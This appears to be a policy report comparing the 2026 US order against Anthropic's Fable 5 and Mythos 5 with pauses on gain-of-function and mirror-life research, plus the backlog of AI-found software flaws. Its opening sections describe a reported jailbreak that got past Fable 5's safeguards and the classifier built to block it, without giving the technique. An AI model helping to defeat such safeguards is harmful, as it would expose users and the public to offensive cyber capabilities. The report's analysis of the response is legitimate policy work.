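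The tests do not fully answer the government's concern. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so a hole in its safeguards might give access to much stronger abilities than the ones Amazon demonstrated. A similar hole in GPT-5.5 could expose only GPT-5.5's own abilities, and an administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. To settle the matter, testers would have to try the bypass on difficult targets and compare the results with those of Mythos 5. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos, but it does not describe such a test.

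CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the fix. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This is surprising, because the same department had shut the model down over a failure of its safeguards. The researchers' assessment concerns how hard the safeguards are to defeat, and does not confirm Anthropic's comparison with other models.

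Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether the Bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of another part of Commerce, CAISI. He did not say what CAISI had concluded before 12 June, so his answer does not show whether anyone in government had compared Fable 5 with other models before the order went out.

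In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, argues that the dispute reflects two different ideas of what to control. One approach restricts a model only if it offers a capability gain. The other restricts any model with a sensitive ability, even if that ability is already common. Hoefer's best argument for the stricter approach is that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

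That argument is strongest for a model whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic, by contrast, could switch off Fable 5 at any time and search its stored customer data for misuse. Another day or two of testing might have given an attacker time to do damage, but officials could still have acted afterward.

### What ended the order

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model, though the Commerce Department eventually accepted much less.

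Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that detects the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the rest, Fable 5 may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic does not say how much more often, so it is hard to judge whether the fix was worth the added false positives. The figure of over 99% applies only to the technique that Amazon reported, and a different jailbreak might work much better.

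In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration as Fable 5, so when the classifier blocks a request and Opus 4.8 answers instead, the user may get equivalent help. If Amazon's examples show everything the bypass could do, the classifier prevented very little harm and mainly inconvenienced programmers. The classifier was much more valuable if the bypass could have reached abilities that only Mythos-class models have.

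Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", and he let the organisations on an attached list use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the permission extended to those organisations' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that it covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained restricted.

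On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a letter seen by Reuters, which DW describes, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to:

- detect and address security risks proactively
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

None of these reported conditions includes a number or a test that Anthropic could fail. Anthropic was already monitoring Fable 5 for misuse, so the promises to cooperate on future models and to report what it found probably mattered more. On the same day, Anthropic made broader commitments to the government and announced that it was drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

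### How strong the order was

Anthropic wrote that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it was recalling. These users could still use Anthropic's older models, so they lost only what Fable 5 added over Opus 4.8. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their work had to change their systems with at most a few hours' notice.

Security teams had more to lose from the order. By 16 June more than 100 security experts and company leaders had signed the open letter asking the government to lift it, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). They argued that the order took the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. Stamos said defenders were racing to fix bugs that Chinese attackers were finding and stockpiling. But Fable 5's safeguards already blocked a lot of security work, and the letter mentions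 that security professionals had joked about them on launch day. Defenders therefore probably lost more when they lost Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released to partners specifically for defensive work.

Investors also had reason to worry, because Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to go public. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank said a lasting restriction would not be great news for American technology firms. The damage would be smaller if investors saw the order as a brief, one-time event.

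On the public evidence, the order was an over-response. If eight other models could do what the bypass allowed, removing Fable 5 prevented almost no harm and could not justify disruption on this scale, however likely misuse was. The government's best defence is that it did not know this on 12 June. Officials had a warning from a credible company and believed the NSA had confirmed it. The developer had also spent two months describing the underlying model as exceptionally dangerous. If there was a realistic chance that the bypass gave access to the full abilities of Mythos 5, a brief pause for testing was reasonable.

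But officials could have gained time with a narrower measure, such as asking Anthropic to make Fable 5 refuse all security-related requests while CAISI tested the bypass. That would not have affected a student who wanted help with an essay. Anthropic could also have offered to do this. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's first position was that it would do nothing because the issue was not real. If that is accurate, the company passed up an easy way to avoid the order, whether or not its technical judgement was correct.

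### Whom it affected

The order distinguished between people by nationality, but the bypass worked the same way for everyone, whether an American criminal or a foreign spy. The shutdown stopped both only because Anthropic could not tell them apart. If it had been able to check users' nationality, it could have obeyed the order in full and still left the bypass open to criminals with US citizenship.

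Including Mythos 5 in the order made little sense as a response to Amazon's report, because the selected partners who used that model already faced fewer safeguards and did not need a jailbreak. A suspicion that a Chinese group had gained access would explain the decision much better, but reviewing the partner list would have been a more precise response. Commerce moved towards that approach on 26 June, when it allowed named organisations to use the more powerful Mythos 5 and kept the public model, Fable 5, offline.

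Meanwhile, models that matched Fable 5 on Amazon's examples remained available. One of them, Kimi K2.7, is Chinese, so the order could not have kept that level of ability from Chinese intelligence services. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, said he had used a less powerful Claude model to infect a machine with ransomware during a demonstration that week.

Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the models they had helped build. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could have kept some of the researchers who understood the safeguards from fixing them. For two weeks, Anthropic had to work without the full help of its staff on a problem that the government considered urgent. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that such orders would encourage Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic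 disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Allied countries had been asking for Mythos since April to find flaws in their own software. The order treated their citizens the same as those of China and Russia. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, called it "cartoonish" for a government that favoured selling advanced AI chips to China to ban Britain from using America's best models. The partial permission of 26 June did not help allies much, since Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations.

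### Retaliation, or a company taken at its word

Many people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. The company had refused a Pentagon contract that would have let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose", because it wanted to rule out their use for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given to an American business, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day proves" the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

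Sacks and a White House official denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Some evidence supports their denials. The administration had worked with Anthropic on access to Mythos Preview in the spring, it asked for a voluntary withdrawal before issuing the order, and it lifted the controls within three weeks. It also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in late June, although this was only a request, while the order to Anthropic was backed by criminal penalties.

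Officials' explanations suggest that their relationship with Anthropic mattered, even if revenge was not a motive. One source told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Another said the solution might be a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". A company's willingness to cooperate is relevant when officials decide whether to compel it to act. But it doesn't show how much a bypass helps an attacker, so a severe flaw at a polite company can be more dangerous than a trivial one at a dismissive company.

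Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. According to Kahn, the security researcher Peter Girnus wrote on X that a company that keeps calling its product a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually. Sacks similarly said that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. Amodei had also argued in an essay that month that the government should be able to block a model that third-party assessment found unacceptably risky.

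These warnings gave officials good reason to take a report about Fable 5's safeguards seriously, but they did not show that this bypass was dangerous, because Anthropic's strongest claims were about the model without those safeguards. Amodei had also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which a private letter from one department could not provide. If Commerce had published a standard for dangerous bypasses and tested several companies' models against it, people would have had less reason to suspect retaliation.

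### How long it lasted

The models were offline for about 18 days, whereas encryption controls lasted decades. But the order had no end date, and Lutnick did not say in advance what Anthropic would have to do to get it lifted. On 18 June, the four members of Congress asked him what criteria he would use, what the timeline was and who would decide. By then, Anthropic's customers had been without the models for six days and could not tell whether to wait or switch to a competitor.

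Some of that time went into building and testing the new classifier. But Anthropic had compared the bypass with GPT-5.5 on the day of the order, which suggests that a government laboratory could have checked the central claim within days. An order lasting perhaps a week, renewable only if tests had found a capability gain, would have given officials time to check the claim and required them to justify each extension.

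Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances change. In July Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, and Kessler answered that developers now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. The threat of controls may make companies more cooperative, even though the order's legal basis is uncertain. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer Mythos 5 abroad once Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, but it said that day that it was still coordinating with the government on access for its international partners.

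## Pausing research on more dangerous viruses

The US government has twice stopped funding experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous, and both pauses lasted far longer than the 18-day order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Scientists had tried a pause of their own before the government's first one.

| Pause | What prompted it | Work that stopped | Planned length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
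| Researchers' moratorium, January 2012 | A dispute over two bird flu papers | Experiments on how H5N1 flu spreads between mammals | 60 days | About a year |
| US funding pause, October 2014 | Accidents in federal laboratories | Some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Until a new policy | Three years and two months |
| US funding suspension, from May 2025 | An executive order | Some experiments on any infectious agent or toxin | Until a new policy, due in September 2025 | Still in force in late November 2026 |

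All three concerned gain-of-function research, experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. Biologists do this routinely, for example when they adapt a virus to grow well in a vaccine factory. The dispute is about the far fewer experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or kill more people.

### The two bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. By the end of 2011 the World Health Organization had counted nearly 600 human cases since 2003, and about 60% of those patients had died. The true death rate was probably lower, because doctors miss mild cases. The virus almost never passed from one person to another.

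In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference that his team had produced an H5N1 virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets because flu affects them much as it affects people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had separately made a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu virus that also spread this way. NIH had helped pay for both projects.

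The experiments showed that H5N1 needed few genetic changes to spread between mammals. Some virologists had doubted that it could spread this way at all. The experiments did not show that either virus would spread between people, or that it would be as deadly as the H5N1 that people caught from birds. Ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air did not die. Kawaoka's virus killed no ferrets, and an existing drug and a trial vaccine worked against it.

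Fouchier told a reporter that his virus was probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make, and most people heard this months before he explained publicly that it spread less easily than seasonal flu.

### A request, a licence and a moratorium

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the teams' conclusions without the methods and genetic details. The journals were free to refuse, but they agreed to wait while officials looked for a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them, such as those checking wild birds for dangerous mutations. Officials never found a workable way to do this.

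Experts convened by the World Health Organization recommended in February 2012 that the papers be published in full after a delay. On 30 March, after reading revised versions that made the limits of the results clearer, the advisory board reversed its position. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

The request to withhold details did little to keep them secret, since reviewers and colleagues had already seen them. But it gave officials about six months, during which they learned that the viruses were less dangerous than they had feared. This was useful to know before the details were published, because publication can't be undone.

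The Dutch government went further and told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal, because European rules on dual-use technology covered the information in it. He argued that the rules exempt basic research, but applied under protest and received the licence in late April. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed one. An appeals court overturned that ruling in 2015 without settling the question, so European virologists still could not be sure when a manuscript counts as an export.

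Meanwhile, in January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers had announced that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days to give governments and the public time to discuss it. They ended the moratorium a year later. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* dates the US government's new rules for H5N1 studies to 21 February 2013, a month after the moratorium ended, so researchers with American funding had to wait a little longer.

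Sixty days was never a realistic amount of time to write rules in several countries. Still, the voluntary moratorium covered laboratories regardless of who funded them, which no single government could do, but it bound only people willing to sign.

The United States had already issued a broader policy in March 2012, on what it called dual-use research of concern. Federal agencies had to check the projects they funded for seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. Lists like this are easy for scientists to follow but quickly go out of date. This one included H5N1 but no coronavirus, although SARS had killed almost 800 people in 2002 and 2003.

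### A funding pause set off by accidents

Federal laboratories disclosed three safety lapses in the summer of 2014. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax that they thought they had killed. The CDC then revealed that it had sent another laboratory a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. On the NIH campus, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s.

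On 17 October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air. It asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. (MERS is a coronavirus that infects camels and sometimes people.)

None of the accidents came from a gain-of-function experiment, and the pause would not have prevented any of them. The obvious remedy was better procedures for killing anthrax samples and searching old freezers. The accidents were still relevant because they showed that even leading laboratories make basic mistakes. If officials raise their estimate of how often pathogens escape, they should worry most about those that would do the most damage. But the gain-of-function experiments had been public for three years by then, and the government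 acted on them only after an anthrax scare, so it was responding to embarrassment at least as much as to evidence.

NIH found that the pause covered 21 of its projects. The pause allowed exemptions for work urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. Over the next three years, NIH exempted 10 of the projects, five on flu and five on MERS.

The pause covered some surveillance and vaccine work because the White House's definition included experiments that made a virus more harmful to mammals. Ordinary mice do not get sick from MERS, so to test a drug or vaccine, scientists had to adapt the virus until it made mice ill. That change met the definition, although it may not make the virus more dangerous to people. Flu laboratories also study whether new strains could become resistant to drugs, and they alter vaccine strains to grow faster. The White House had excluded routine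 testing of natural viruses, but scientists often can't know beforehand whether a test will produce a stronger strain.

After exemptions, the pause was fairly small, with eleven projects on hold out of the tens of thousands that NIH supports. It seriously set back the scientists involved, especially students who needed results to finish a degree, but the rest of virology continued.

### How likely an escape was

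Officials could not easily judge whether eleven was too many, because experts disagreed widely about the danger. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby used records of laboratory infections to estimate that work with a flu virus that could spread between people had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory per year. They multiplied this by the number of deaths a pandemic could cause and got an average of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year.

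Fouchier replied in 2015 that his laboratory had many extra protections, such as vaccinated staff. He calculated that an escape leading to spread between people should happen less than once in 33 billion years. Even the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, once in 10,000 years, is more than three million times as high as his. Whether almost any restriction would be justified or almost none depends on which estimate is used.

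Fouchier's figure is hard to believe because he multiplied the failure probabilities of several precautions as if they were independent. A careless manager or a flood can defeat more than one precaution at once. Lipsitch and Inglesby, however, based their figure on accidents at laboratories that were mostly less well protected than his.

NIH paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to compare the risks and benefits of gain-of-function experiments. In its 2016 report, Gryphon found that most of them add little to the risk of working with natural strains. A few could make a pandemic more likely or worse, mainly by making a coronavirus or bird flu spread more easily or by helping a flu virus escape people's existing immunity. Gryphon also found benefits that other methods could not easily provide, including faster-growing vaccine strains and animals in which to test MERS drugs.

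Gryphon's study mostly compared strains with one another. It did not establish how often viruses escape, because laboratories had kept too little data on their accidents. The study therefore helped officials decide which experiments to worry about, but it left the size of the risk uncertain, and that was what Fouchier and his critics had disagreed about. Requiring laboratories to report accidents would have cost little and begun to resolve the question.

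In May 2016 the advisory board concluded that only a small subset of the research needed extra oversight, and said what should replace the pause. The government took another 19 months to act on this advice, and the projects stayed on hold in the meantime.

### The panel that saw three projects

NIH's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), ended the pause on 19 December 2017. A panel of officials would review a proposal before funding if scientists could reasonably expect it to create or use an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one likely both to spread widely among people and to cause serious illness or death. Reviewers asked whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. The rules exempted surveillance and vaccine development, which corrected the main mistake of the 2014 pause.

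Klotz and Koblentz, who advise an arms control group, found the principles reasonable but thought the review process could be stronger. NIH chose which proposals to send to the panel, so the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether anyone else should examine it.

By early 2023 the panel had reviewed three projects. It had approved further work by Fouchier and Kawaoka, and a journalist made this public in 2019. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that HHS would not publish the panel's reasoning or name its members. According to Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, critics complain that the panel let almost everything through unchanged and never saw coronavirus experiments that NIH funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH officials have denied that this work met the definition.

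Some virologists had the opposite complaint. They said that years of uncertainty had discouraged young scientists from studying how flu spreads, and that the definition was so vague that nobody could tell in advance which experiments would need review.

Three reviews in five years could mean either that very few scientists proposed such experiments or that NIH sent too few of the proposals to the panel. An outside body could have found out which by checking a random sample of the proposals NIH had not sent, but the 2017 rules did not provide for such a body.

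Covid-19, whose origin remains disputed, changed the argument by showing that a pathogen can be disastrous without killing a large share of the people it infects. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that the advisory board wanted to review experiments on pathogens with lower death rates too. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2023), the board had begun discussing reforms in January 2020 but then put them on hold to deal with the pandemic. Public interest in the rules for risky virus research peaked soon afterwards.

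### The 2024 policy and the order that replaced it

In May 2024, the Biden administration issued a policy that merged the separate rules on dual-use research and pandemic pathogens and covered more pathogens. It required the strictest review for experiments that might create a pandemic threat or revive an extinct pathogen. Universities and funders had a year to prepare.

Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus. He found it clearer and more specific than the old guidance but regretted that the public would learn little about the projects under review. Other supporters called the existing restrictions insufficient and welcomed firm rules on whether and how the riskiest work could go ahead, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's summary of their article. Britschgi notes that the policy kept a flaw from 2017, because funding agencies would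 still decide which experiments got the toughest review.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but nobody found out how well it would work, because President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the day before. He ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries of concern, and a suspension of such research elsewhere until his science office wrote a replacement policy. He gave the office 120 days.

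The definition was much wider than the one in 2014. It covered research on any infectious agent or toxin that could have significant consequences for society and that sought or achieved at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful
- defeating immunity or a vaccine
- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
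- making people more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct agent

The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that experts quoted in *Science* called the order's wording vague and overly broad and feared it would stop valuable, low-risk studies. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order.

In its *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 18 June, NIH told scientists to check their own projects by the end of the month and said it would accept no requests for exceptions. Nearly half the projects covered by the 2014 pause had eventually received an exception.

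### Tuberculosis instead of bird flu

In July 2025 NIH suspended more than 40 grants. At least 22 were for tuberculosis research, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), a patient advocacy organisation that campaigns for such research. Twelve of the 22 fell under the category for making an agent resistant to treatment.

Tuberculosis often becomes resistant to antibiotics by itself. To find out how, scientists commonly grow the bacteria with an antibiotic and study the ones that survive. Read literally, the definition covers these experiments because they produce a resistant strain. But resistant tuberculosis already circulates in many countries, so another resistant strain in a laboratory adds very little danger. Treatment Action Group also found that some of the suspended studies were trying to weaken the bacterium.

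People who wanted much tighter restrictions also disliked the list, which included almost no virology. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a prominent critic of gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that NIH staff had failed to report the dangerous projects they oversaw. He counted dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses that met the definition but continued.

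NIH said, in a post reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, that staff at its infectious disease institute had identified the projects that might qualify and then wrongly removed some based on their own judgment. Matthew Memoli, the agency's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. Treatment Action Group cites a more critical account in the *Washington Post*, in which Memoli overruled experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that they had considered safe. He also flagged another 172 grants for possible suspension.

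Pausing every project that might qualify and reviewing them afterwards can be sensible if the review takes two weeks, because an interrupted experiment can usually resume after that. When the review takes more than a year, staff leave, animals die and samples spoil, and projects suspended by mistake suffer as much as the dangerous ones. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were making the country more vulnerable to infectious disease.

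If Ebright is right about the virology projects, the response was mistargeted, because NIH stopped a lot of work with a small capability gain and let much of the work that had prompted the order continue. To fix that, NIH needed a definition that compared each experiment with what nature already produces, and reviewers who did not run the programmes they were judging. Making the order stricter or milder would not have been enough.

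### A deadline missed by ten months

The replacement policy was due on 2 September 2025. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who advised NIH on the drafts until it let him go that August, told Britschgi that there was no practical reason to miss the deadline. He said officials had mostly argued about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds.

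The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. NIH announced it eight days later. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

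The new policy replaces those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It keeps the seven outcomes with some changes, such as covering increased susceptibility in animals and plants as well as people. Federal money may not pay for research that is meant to produce one of the outcomes, does produce one, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, if it could seriously harm society. Research that merely could produce such an outcome needs a recommendation from a new independent review body, which must check that the research is not prohibited. The body should normally answer within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency or when national security requires it.

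The policy fixes some old problems. A single body outside the funding agencies will review the proposals. It may audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have declared harmless, which could finally show how many dangerous ones go unreported. It must publish an annual report, and the White House science office must review the policy at least every four years.

The definition is still vague because nobody has said how large a risk is "substantial". A flu experiment with a 5% chance of producing a more transmissible strain could be forbidden or only need review. The scientist makes the first judgement, and if it is wrong, the university can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Cautious scientists will probably report far too much or avoid the subject. A footnote says that reviewers should weigh the potential for new treatments against the harm, but elsewhere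 the policy describes some research as too risky in any circumstance.

Lipsitch said the policy could be too permissive or too restrictive, depending on how agencies apply it (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, argued for spending on safer laboratories and training instead of banning the work (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

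### What was in force in late 2026

The 2025 suspension continued under the new policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, keeps every flagged project on hold until agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up the review body. The review body was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November. One passage of the policy gives agencies 180 days for their guidance instead of 120, so an agency could claim it has until mid-January 2027.

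On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still showed no NIH guidance on the policy and described the flagged projects as paused. By then, NIH had published guidance on a different biosecurity rule, about screening orders for synthetic DNA. NIH was also considering comments on a draft of general laboratory safety rules, its *Request for Comment* (2026), which would cover all biohazards, not just genetically altered ones.

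A tuberculosis researcher whose grant NIH suspended in July 2025 had waited 16 months without a decision on whether the project was dangerous. The 2014 pause lasted longer overall, but NIH began granting exemptions within a few months. A deadline would have protected the researcher by automatically restoring funding if NIH had not shown within, say, 90 days that the project met the definition.

### Research that the government does not pay for

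None of these federal pauses stopped companies or foundations from paying for the research themselves. The 2026 policy goes a little further by requiring any university that takes federal life sciences money to check all its research, including privately funded work, for dangerous projects and report them to its main federal funder every year. But the ban applies only to federally funded research. Institutions without federal money are "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and those that do not may find it harder to get federal funds later.

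The policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping research it doesn't cover would take legislation, and it leaves private research to a working group. Legislatures can restrict private research. In 2023, Florida banned research likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen, regardless of who funds it, though researchers can avoid a state ban by moving an experiment to another state.

This gap mattered less in 2011, when NIH funded both of the teams whose work caused alarm, but it becomes more important as equipment gets cheaper and private laboratories can do more. A ban on federal funding could also push dangerous work towards funders with less oversight, or to countries with weaker rules. The US government would then know less about the experiments than when it paid for them.

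### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody could yet make. Many biological molecules have two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars.

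Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so the scientists feared that a mirror bacterium would go unrecognised and could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and most antibiotics would probably not work against it. It might survive outdoors and spread, because some nutrients have no handedness and it could digest them.

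"Confronting risks of mirror life" was published with a 299-page technical report. It estimated that mirror bacteria were at least ten years away and would need a large investment. It recommended that scientists not make them, and that funders not pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. It did not oppose making individual mirror molecules, which could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Some of the scientists who wrote it were giving up their own plans, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell.

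The evidence was necessarily indirect. Chemists can test how immune cells respond to mirror proteins, but a complete test of a mirror bacterium would require making one, which would itself create the danger. By contrast, officials can test an AI model on an isolated computer and delete the results.

Even so, a ban is easy to justify. No laboratory has a mirror bacterium, so a ban now would not interrupt any experiments or delay a treatment that patients are waiting for. Because it would disrupt so little, even a low probability of a very large harm is enough to justify it. In ten years there might be companies, careers and unfinished projects to defend, as there were for flu research in 2011.

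Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss what limits to set on mirror-life research. They found it much easier to agree about creating a complete mirror organism than about the steps towards it. A mirror ribosome, for example, could help drug companies produce mirror proteins cheaply, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell.

The US government responded 19 months after the warning, with a footnote in its July 2026 policy that adds mirror organisms to the research it will not fund. This was quick for biosecurity policy, and well before the danger was likely to arise. Like the rest of the policy, the footnote does not bind private laboratories or foreign governments, and it allows purely computational design unless a country or institution of concern is involved. It also mentions only the creation of mirror organisms, so a laboratory building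 a mirror ribosome would have to decide for itself whether its work was too close to creating one.

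## Responses that came late or stayed small

The US government stopped funding mirror organisms years before anyone was likely to make one. Most disclosures leave governments less time to act. Officials who do little after a disclosure may have judged correctly that the danger was small or that a stronger measure would do more damage than it prevented.

Inaction is an under-response if people knew about a harm, a cheap measure was available at the time, and nobody took it while it could still help. "Nobody" includes companies and volunteers, because a government has little reason to step in when a developer has already fixed the problem. The test has to rely on what people knew then, not on how things turned out.

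### The repair backlog

Anthropic uses its models to look for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read, use and modify. It reports the flaws to the maintainers, the people who look after each program's code, often as volunteers. Anthropic updated a public dashboard that tracks these reports on 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). A message on the Openwall site records the figures for May, six weeks after the launch of Project Glasswing (Openwall, 2026).

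| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched rose from 6% to 12%, but between the two dates they received about 21 reports a day and patched about 3. Not all of the 4,458 reported flaws are real, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check.

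Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted far fewer repairs. He found 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The ledger also contained 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen 2026), the counts differ because Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied, while VulnCheck counts only entries that the ledger marks as fixed. The higher count is therefore probably more accurate. Neither includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find with Anthropic's models and fix in their own products.

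VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's ledger gained only 15 fixes in the eight weeks after 8 September. That figure probably exaggerates the slowdown, because Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells vulnerability data.

### Why people are the bottleneck

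Models improved at finding software flaws much faster than anyone hired people to deal with those flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities in one academic test at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

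The first delay comes before maintainers learn of a flaw. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers. Some of the remaining 4,100 or so are duplicates or bugs that a maintainer would not bother to fix. Anthropic acknowledges that many others are real and that it has not reported them because it lacks the capacity.

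The second delay is in fixing the flaws. Luta Security, Katie Moussouris's company, points out that even when an AI model writes a patch, people have to check that the patch does not break something else. A large organisation such as Mozilla can do this quickly, but a project with two volunteers cannot, however good the reports are.

Many reports are also wrong or exaggerated, and a maintainer has to read them to find out. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer program curl, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November. Of the 34 he published, he rejected 19 and confirmed six as low severity, and nine were still pending. Cornelißen notes that maintainers also rate many flaws as less severe than Claude does. Since 26 October, curl has required people to file less serious reports in public, which takes up less of its private security process.

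Other maintainers have had better experiences. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can confirm those immediately.

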